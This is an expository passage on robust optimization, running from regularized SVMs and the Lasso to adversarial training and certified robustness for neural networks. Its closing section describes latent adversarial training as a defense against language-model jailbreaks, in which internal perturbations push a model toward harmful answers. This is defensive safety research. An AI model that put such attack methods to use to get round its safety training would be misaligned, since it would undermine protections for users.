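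Giving each of m examples its own budget of size c can have the same effect as a penalty coefficient as large as mc. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative, and they use it to explain Trafalis and Gilbert's earlier finding that ordinary regularized classifiers often outperform robust ones with separate budgets when the errors are non-adversarial noise. But if an opponent can alter every input, separate budgets are the correct model.

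The assumption about misclassified examples also limits the theorem. If the only training example is the one above with a margin of 2, a shared budget of 0.4 gives a worst-case loss of 0.4. The formula with the penalty gives 1.4, because most of the budget is used to bring the margin down to 1. In such cases the penalized loss is only an upper bound. This matters in practice because many support vector machines first map the inputs to new features, and with the popular Gaussian kernel a linear classifier can always separate the mapped examples. The theorem then covers errors in the mapped features, which are harder to interpret than errors in the original measurements.

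Xu and colleagues also used robustness to explain why regularized classifiers work well on new data, even when no adversary alters it. They treat each new example as a slightly altered copy of a training example with the same label. As the number of examples grows, the share of new examples they can pair this way, within any fixed distance, approaches 100 percent. The regularization penalty accounts for the differences within the pairs.

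### The Lasso and errors in whole features

The Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. It tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which makes the model easier to interpret. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, derived it from errors in the columns of X, each of which holds one feature's values for all the examples. If the error δⱼ in column j can be any vector of Euclidean length at most cⱼ, independently of the other columns, the worst-case residual is

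‖Xw − y‖ + c₁|w₁| + … + cₙ|wₙ|.

The triangle inequality shows that the residual cannot be larger. To reach this value, let u be the unit vector in the direction of y − Xw, and set δⱼ = −cⱼu if wⱼ is positive and δⱼ = cⱼu if it is negative. Each column then lengthens the residual by cⱼ|wⱼ|. With equal bounds and features scaled to the same length, this is the Lasso, except that the Lasso normally squares the residual. As with the support vector machine, squaring changes only the penalty coefficient. The theorem now appears in textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

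As in Soyster's model, all the columns can reach their worst values together, since every column's error points along the same vector u. In regression, this caution has the useful side effect of keeping some weights at zero. Suppose wⱼ is zero, cⱼ is 0.4, and the inner product of column j with u is 0.3. Giving the feature a small weight t would shorten the residual by about 0.3t but add 0.4t to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero. An error of length 0.3, which is within the allowed 0.4, would be enough to remove the feature's correlation with the residual, so the feature's apparent usefulness could be due to measurement error.

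Bounding the columns' errors jointly gives other penalties. If the vector of column-error lengths has norm at most c, the penalty is c times the dual norm of w. With the Euclidean norm, this is El Ghaoui and Lebret's model without errors in y. Xu and colleagues also mention a budgeted version in which at most k features contain errors, each of length at most c. The penalty is then c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights.

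An algorithm is stable if its output changes little when one training example is removed. Xu and colleagues prove that algorithms that favour sparse solutions, such as the Lasso, cannot be stable, even though the Lasso protects against errors in the features. If two features are nearly identical, for example, a slight change in the data can decide which of them gets a weight of zero.

### Where robustness and regularization part

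Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, determined when a robust regression problem is equivalent to a penalized one. The table lists some of their results for m examples with errors only in X, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

| Measure of the residuals | Errors in X | Added to the loss |
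|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Squares add up to at most ρ² | ρ‖w‖₂ |
| Euclidean length | Largest singular value at most ρ | ρ‖w‖₂ |
| Euclidean length | Each column of length at most ρ | ρ‖w‖₁ |
| Euclidean length | Each entry at most ρ | Between ρ‖w‖₁ and √m·ρ‖w‖₁ |
| Sum of absolute values | Each entry at most ρ | mρ‖w‖₁ |
| Largest absolute value | Each entry at most ρ | ρ‖w‖₁ |

The fourth row is the box set from earlier sections, and it is the only one in the table without an equivalent penalty. Under the box, the error in each example's prediction can be anything up to s = ρ‖w‖₁ in either direction. The worst-case residual is therefore

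√((|r₁| + s)² + … + (|rₘ| + s)²).

Suppose there are 100 examples and s = 0.1. If every residual is 1 or −1, their Euclidean length is 10 and the worst case is 11. If one residual is 10 and the rest are zero, the length is again 10, but the worst case is only 10.15, so the same weights would need two different penalties. With the sum of absolute values, each example always adds exactly s. An equivalent penalty can therefore exist even with separate budgets for the examples, but not when errors of the same size add more to the loss for some examples than for others, as with the hinge loss and least squares.

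Bertsimas and Copenhaver state that the robust and penalized problems may have no solution in common, whatever the coefficient of the penalty. For example, suppose a model with one feature is fitted to eleven examples that all have the input 1, and that ten have the target 1 and one has the target 0. Least squares gives a weight of 10/11, or 0.909. Any penalty on the size of the weight can only lower it, but protection against errors of up to 0.1 in each input raises it to 0.967. This happens because the robust loss for each example is (|r| + s)² = r² + 2s|r| + s², where r is the residual and s is the most that the input error can add to its size. The loss therefore contains a multiple of the absolute residual, which gives an outlier less influence than the squared residual does.

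Bertsimas and Copenhaver also prove that every penalty that is a norm has a matching uncertainty set. If g is the norm that measures the residuals and h is any other norm, adding the penalty ρh(w) is equivalent to guarding against the worst error matrix Δ among those with g(Δw) ≤ ρh(w) for every w. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the set is defined using the penalty and nothing ensures that real errors look like the matrices in the set.

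Their results extend to problems where the unknown is a matrix, such as predicting missing film ratings. A standard penalty for these problems is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is also equivalent to protection against a certain set of errors. Despite its name, the popular method robust principal component analysis is not a robust counterpart of ordinary principal component analysis under their model of errors.

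Starting from a different loss can also change the form of the robust problem. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) replaces the hinge loss with misclassification error and minimizes its worst case over a set of probability distributions close to the training data. For linear classifiers, this is equivalent to minimizing a penalized ramp loss, which resembles the hinge loss but stops rising once an example is clearly misclassified. This loss is not convex, but standard descent methods seemed to find the global minimum in experiments.

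### Experiments with robust classifiers

In *Robust Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) derived versions of support vector machines, logistic regression and decision trees that are robust to errors in the features and in the labels, and tested them on 75 data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. For logistic regression, which replaces the hinge loss with the smooth function ln(1 + exp(−margin)), errors in the features again lower the margin by up to ρ‖w‖\*.

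A wrong label reverses the sign of the margin. In the table of four examples above, the most harmful single label error would be on the example with a margin of 3, raising its loss from 0 to 4. Protection against wrong labels therefore discourages very confident predictions, while protection against small errors in the features matters most for examples near the boundary.

Robustness improved accuracy on new data for most of the 75 data sets, compared with the same methods without regularization. The gains were largest on difficult problems with many features, averaging 5.3 percent for support vector machines, 4.0 percent for logistic regression and 1.3 percent for decision trees. These gains are weak evidence that the choice of uncertainty set matters, because an ordinary regularization penalty is already a form of protection. The experiments on synthetic data are better evidence, because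 the robust methods also outperformed regularized ones there. But the experimenters controlled the errors in that data, so the set could match them more closely than it would in practice.

In *Stable Classification* (2022), Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov used robust optimization to address instability, where small changes in the training data produce a very different model. They applied it to four methods, including support vector machines and logistic regression, on 30 data sets, and found improvements over the original methods.

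### Reading a penalty as an uncertainty set

An analyst who knows how the data go wrong can use these results to derive a penalty. If a laboratory instrument has a known error for each feature, the Lasso theorem gives each weight its own coefficient cⱼ. When the errors are unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training examples in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction and size of the differences indicate which norm and coefficient to use. If the analyst has a probability distribution for the total error, c can be the level that the total stays below with, for example, 95 percent probability. The penalized loss is then, with at least that probability, an upper bound on the loss with the true inputs.

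Scaling the features also changes the uncertainty set. A penalty on the Euclidean length of w implies that errors of one unit are equally plausible in every feature. If an analyst converts a height from metres to centimetres and keeps the same penalty coefficient, the protection against errors in height becomes 100 times smaller. Analysts commonly scale all features to the same variance, which implies that features that vary more also contain larger errors. This is often reasonable, but a feature can vary widely and still be measured precisely.

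Inferring the set from a penalty is less reliable, because different sets can give the same penalty. In the table of regression results, limiting the largest singular value allows many more error matrices than limiting the sum of squares, yet both add ρ‖w‖₂ because the worst error is the same. A penalty on ‖w‖₁ can come from errors in whole columns in regression, or from coordinate-wise errors with a shared budget in a support vector machine. Analysts also usually choose the coefficient that predicts best on held-out data, which need not be a good estimate of the size of the errors.

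The regularization coefficient is a total budget shared by all the training examples, not a radius for each one. For a support vector machine with 1,000 training examples and a coefficient of 4, the matching uncertainty set lets one example move by 4, or all of them by 0.004 each. Protecting against an opponent who can move every input by 4 requires a separate budget for each example, a formulation researchers later used for neural networks.

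## What carries over to neural networks, 2017 to 2026

A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks that recognize images have a serious weakness: changes to the pixels that are too small to see can often make them give a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this weakness as a problem in robust optimization. They gave every example its own budget and chose the weights θ to

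minimize the average over examples (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The maximum runs over all changes δ in a set S. The usual choice of S is a box set, which lets every pixel value change by up to ε. Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form back to Wald.

Unlike the hard constraints in earlier sections, an average loss allows for failures. An image that the network misclassifies under some allowed change raises the average but does not make the problem infeasible. A trained network therefore classifies only a share of images correctly under every allowed change, and even the best networks fail on many images.

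### Why there is no exact counterpart

For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives the worst-case loss exactly. A network's loss is neither concave nor convex in δ, so this method fails, and so do the others from the section on solvable counterparts. Consider a very small network with one input and two ReLU units. The input can change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the correct label leads its closest rival by

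1.2 − 2 max(0, δ) + 4 max(0, δ − 0.5).

The lead is 1.2 at δ = 0, falls to 0.2 at δ = 0.5 and returns to 1.2 at δ = 1. The network is robust because the lead is always positive, but checking only the two ends of the interval would miss the worst case at δ = 0.5.

Finding the worst change is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, so there is no tractable exact counterpart unless P = NP. An integer program can describe the problem exactly, but exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

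Choosing the weights is also a non-convex problem, whereas the repeated-game method described earlier requires a function that is convex in the decision and concave in the data. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* that their training algorithm converges to the robust optimum under the same two conditions. They then applied it to deep networks, which satisfy neither condition, so the evidence that it works on them is experimental.

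### Searching for the worst change

Mądry and colleagues replaced the exact maximum with a search called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in S and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value outside its allowed interval to the nearest endpoint, and repeats both steps. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but the loss still fell steadily in training.

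An opponent could make any change that the search finds, so the loss from that change is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can be loose. In the small network, a search that starts at δ = 0.3 reaches the worst case at δ = 0.5, but one that starts at δ = −0.5 stops there, with a lead of 1.2, because the slope is zero.

Mądry and colleagues found that large networks behave better than this example suggests. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much worse changes. Neither the measurement nor the conjecture rules out a rare, much worse change.

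More searching for pixel changes that fool a network usually lowers its measured accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2 percent accuracy against one search of 40 steps, but 89.3 percent against 20 searches of 100 steps each. A weak search can badly overstate accuracy. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70 percent accuracy when pixel values between 0 and 1 could change by 0.7. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier can label.

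### A bound from the other side

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) bounds the worst case from above. Suppose the input z to a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The unit's output is then at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the output's values at l and u. Replacing each unit with these three inequalities allows some outputs that the network cannot produce, but it turns the search for the worst case into a linear program.

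By weak duality, any feasible point of the dual program gives a valid bound. In the small network, the output of the unit that lowers the lead is at most (1 + δ)/2. The output of the other unit is at least α(δ − 0.5), for any α between 0 and 1. The lead is therefore at least

1.2 − (1 + δ) + 4α(δ − 0.5).

Wong and Kolter avoid optimizing over α by setting it to u/(u − l), which is 0.25 here. The expression then equals −0.3 for every δ. Choosing α = 0 would give a weaker bound of −0.8. The relaxation never certifies a network that isn't robust, but it can fail to certify one that is, as it does here, where the true worst lead is 0.2.

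This makes it a safe approximation in the older sense, with a proven guarantee. The dual norm also appears again. For a box of radius ε, the bound contains ε times a sum of absolute values, and for other norms the corresponding dual norm replaces that sum. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network computes the bound, once the limits l and u are known.

In their MNIST experiments, an ordinary network had an error rate of 1.07 percent on unaltered digits and 82 percent under attack, and the relaxation could not certify any digits. The network trained with the relaxation had error rates of 1.80 percent without an attack and 4.11 percent under attack, with a proven upper limit of 5.82 percent. Its worst-case error rate for changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel value is therefore between 4.11 and 5.82 percent. On photographs of house numbers, the range was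 wider, from 33.7 to 40.7 percent.

A simpler method, interval bound propagation, calculates a separate interval for every value in every layer. In the small network, its lower bound on the lead is −0.8, because it combines the largest output of one unit with the smallest output of the other, although no single δ produces both. The box set has the same weakness when it ignores links between prices. Yet networks trained with intervals have better guarantees than those trained with tighter relaxations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize. In a robust linear program, a tighter safe approximation can only help, so this part of the older theory does not carry over.

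The best recent methods, including the one by Melis and colleagues, train on a weighted mix of the loss from a search and the loss from interval bounds. This mix is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Any guarantee comes from a separate program that, after training, tries to prove that the network is robust on each image.

### The norm decides what is protected

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The most common uncertainty set lets each number change by up to 8/255. If all of them change by that much, the Euclidean length of the change is

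(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

Researchers also use a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5. It allows a single number to change by 0.5, about 16 times what the box allows, but if all the numbers change equally, each can change by only 2.3/255. Neither set contains the other, so a network trained for one is not guaranteed to be robust over the other.

Guarantees translate poorly between the two norms because the dimension is so high. The smallest ball that contains the box has a radius of 55ε, compared with 1.7ε for the three features in the previous section. A proof for all changes of Euclidean length up to 108/255, a common target, therefore covers coordinate-wise changes of only 1.9/255. In the other direction, a proof for coordinate-wise changes of 8/255 covers a Euclidean ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.03. These conversions are geometric and hold for any classifier.

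### An informed opponent removes the discount

The probability guarantees for ellipsoidal and budgeted sets allow a smaller reserve because independent errors partly cancel. In the purchasing problem, a supplier who controls all 100 prices can raise them together, which brings the bill to 120 when the reserve is 106.

The gap between the effects of random and worst-case errors is larger for images because there are more errors to cancel. A linear score might give all 3,072 numbers in an image weights of the same size. If each number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the standard deviation of the score's change is about 1/55 of the change an opponent can cause by choosing the signs. A network that withstands random noise may therefore fail when an opponent chooses much smaller changes.

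An opponent can do more damage when it knows more about the network. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network using the same seven-step search each time. Accuracy fell from 87.3 to 50.0 percent when the search used the network itself, to 64.2 percent when it used a separately trained copy, and to 86.0 percent when it used a copy trained without any protection. Keeping the network secret is still a weak substitute for a guarantee, because an opponent may obtain the weights or build a better copy.

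The size of the set must therefore depend on what the opponent can do. If the supplier could raise only 30 prices, the budget would describe a real limit, and a reserve of 106 would certainly be enough. A network likewise has no guarantee against an informed opponent who makes changes outside its set. For images, the usual criterion is that an altered picture should still look the same to a person, which explains small radii such as 8/255 but does not determine an exact value.

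Probability still matters for estimating the share of images that are protected. The opponent chooses the change to each image but not the image itself, so the share protected in a random test sample is a valid estimate of the share among new images from the same source.

### What protection costs

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly, and the loss of clean accuracy is the closest equivalent of the price of robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models on the public leaderboard RobustBench with undefended ones. Attacked accuracy there is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The last column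 gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for all models that Bunzel could compare with an undefended model of exactly the same design.

| Images and allowed change | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Best undefended model, clean | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 |
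| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

The first row is a large improvement on 2017, when the network by Mądry and colleagues had 87.3 percent clean accuracy and 45.8 percent under their strongest attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may understate what is possible now. The comparison of models by design is also imperfect. One robust ImageNet model scored 0.4 points higher than its undefended counterpart, but Bunzel used the counterpart's original training recipe instead of a later, improved one.

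Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a program proves that no allowed change alters the network's correct answer. Melis and colleagues report it for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | 48.5% | not given | 35.3% |
| Search and intervals (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
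| SortNet, a special design with limited sensitivity | 54.8% | not given | 40.4% |

The zero in the first row comes from only ten images, none of which the program could certify within 1,000 seconds. That network's true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere up to 42 percent. The network trained with both methods has bounds less than one point apart, but it lost 20 points of clean accuracy. The loss is much smaller with a smaller radius. For changes of up to 2/255, the same method reached 79.2 percent clean and 65.1 percent certified accuracy.

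These certified figures may be somewhat too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were always worse. They also compared methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy and found that progress at 8/255 has stalled, with older methods such as plain intervals still among the best there.

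Another approach limits how sensitive the network is to its input. If a change of Euclidean length 1 can never alter the lead by more than K, a lead of m protects against every change shorter than m/K. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that such networks provide a certificate with a single forward pass. K is usually calculated by multiplying the limits for the separate layers, which can make it far too high. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep K close to the network's true limit by using layers that preserve the length of every change. On ImageNet, their largest model reached 57.0 percent clean accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy for a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0 and 22.4 percent.

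### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that robustness can conflict with accuracy. In their example, the label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 percent of the time.

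An opponent who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of the average to −0.03y, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9 percent of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change this small cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature therefore keeps its 95 percent accuracy. As in the purchasing problem, an opponent who shifts all the values together removes the advantage of pooling independent errors.

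The theorem holds for every possible classifier, however much data it learns from. The opponent's change makes an example's weak features look exactly like those of an example with the opposite label. An altered example whose strong feature is right therefore looks the same as an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, and a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. Because the strong feature is right in 95 percent of examples and wrong in 5 percent, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy.

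One reply is that real images may be better separated. Suppose that any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart. An image changed by at most ε is then still more than ε from every image with another label, so giving it the label of its nearest neighbour is always correct, and no trade-off is necessary. Wong and Kolter illustrated this with well-spaced points in a plane, where their training method produced a network with no robust errors. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is consistent with this, because the two classes in their example overlap.

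Separation between classes in a finite collection of images is weak evidence of separation among new images, and it does not show how to train the right classifier. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong search for adversarial perturbations gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make networks of that size accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. This is similar, though only by analogy, to the finding that protecting a linear program against uncertainty worsens its objective only slightly when it has many nearly optimal solutions.

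Extra data can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with robust training. Hu and colleagues added artificially generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained the same network of 256 million weights. Clean accuracy rose from 85.0 to 88.2 percent, and certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 108/255 rose from 43.3 to 54.9 percent. Part of the usual loss therefore comes from too little data. Tsipras and colleagues found that more data had the opposite effect when they compared robust with standard training on MNIST. Robust training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples but reduced it when there were many.

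People can still recognize photographs after changes of 8/255, which suggests that much of the present loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score lower than machines on some tests, perhaps because machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust model may be unable to keep the last few points of clean accuracy. The theorem shows that a loss can be unavoidable, but whether it is unavoidable for photographs remains an empirical question.

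### Changes outside the trained set

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it just above that limit. The network did well against changes limited by Euclidean distance, for which they had not trained it. However, they measured this by searching for changes that fool the network, so the result is only an upper limit on its true accuracy.

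*Auto-ART* (2026) makes the same point about more recent networks, reporting that tests of ten leaderboard models with several norms exposed worst-case failures that the usual single-norm test missed. Many real changes to an input do not fit into a small ball of any norm. Wong and Kolter mention printed glasses that fooled a face recognition system, and simple rotations and shifts of an image. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255, although the image looks the same.

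The obvious remedy is to train for several sets at once. *S2O* (2026) combines limits of 8/255 on the change to each coordinate, 1.5 on the Euclidean norm of the change and 12 on the sum of absolute changes. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks, so the joint accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies and can be much lower. If the network classifies 70 percent of images correctly under one attack and 60 percent under another, it classifies between 30 and 60 percent correctly under both. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found lower robust accuracy when the attack could use any of three norms.

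Joining sets is easier for linear constraints than for networks, because protection against several sets also covers every weighted average of their members. A network's lead can be smaller at a weighted average than at any of the points averaged. The small network has a lead of 1.2 at both δ = −1 and δ = 1, but only 0.2 at δ = 0.5, which is a weighted average of the two. A network that withstands each of three attacks may therefore still fail against a mixture of them.

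### Fixed weights and outputs that respond

In the terms used in the section on adjustable decisions, the weights are decisions fixed in advance, the output is a decision made after the data arrive, and the network is the decision rule. However, a planner who waits for demand observes the true demand, whereas the network receives only the altered image. If an opponent can alter a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog so that they become identical, no rule can label both correctly.

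A network can also withhold its prediction. Wong and Kolter proposed checking whether the network predicts the same label for every image within ε of the one it receives. If it does, it must also give the original image that label, because the original is one of those images. The check therefore catches every allowed change that alters the network's prediction, but it also raises some false alarms.

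Updating a network's weights after each new attack resembles solving a planning problem again when new data arrive, except that the attacker can then study the new weights. In the min-max problem, the attacker therefore chooses an attack after the weights are set.

### Bounded changes inside language models

A language model reads words, and a word cannot change by 8/255. Researchers therefore apply the changes to the numbers that the model computes internally, a method called latent adversarial training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the details of one version. For each harmful request, the training data contain a harmless answer y and a harmful answer y′. If h is the vector of internal values, the weights minimize

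max over ‖δ‖ < 6 of [L(h + δ, y) − L(h + δ, y′)].

The change δ makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training does the opposite. The search for δ takes 16 steps, and the changes are applied at four points in the model, from the embedding layer to layer 24. Training lasts 500 steps and adjusts only a small set of added weights.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the method to personality statements. The search pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. The argument for working inside the model is that internal values represent general concepts more directly than words do, so training may have longer-lasting effects. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that a less compute-intensive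 version, which avoids retraining all the weights, gives a better balance between robustness and computation.

The min-max form is the same as for images, and the search again gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The uncertainty set is harder to interpret. A limit of 8/255 describes what an opponent may do to an image, but it is unclear which rewordings of a request a limit of 6 on internal values covers, and a clever rewording could move those values further. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel have the same difficulty. A proof for every internal change shorter than 6 would therefore guarantee safe answers to every harmful request only if someone also showed that the requests an opponent can write stay within that distance.
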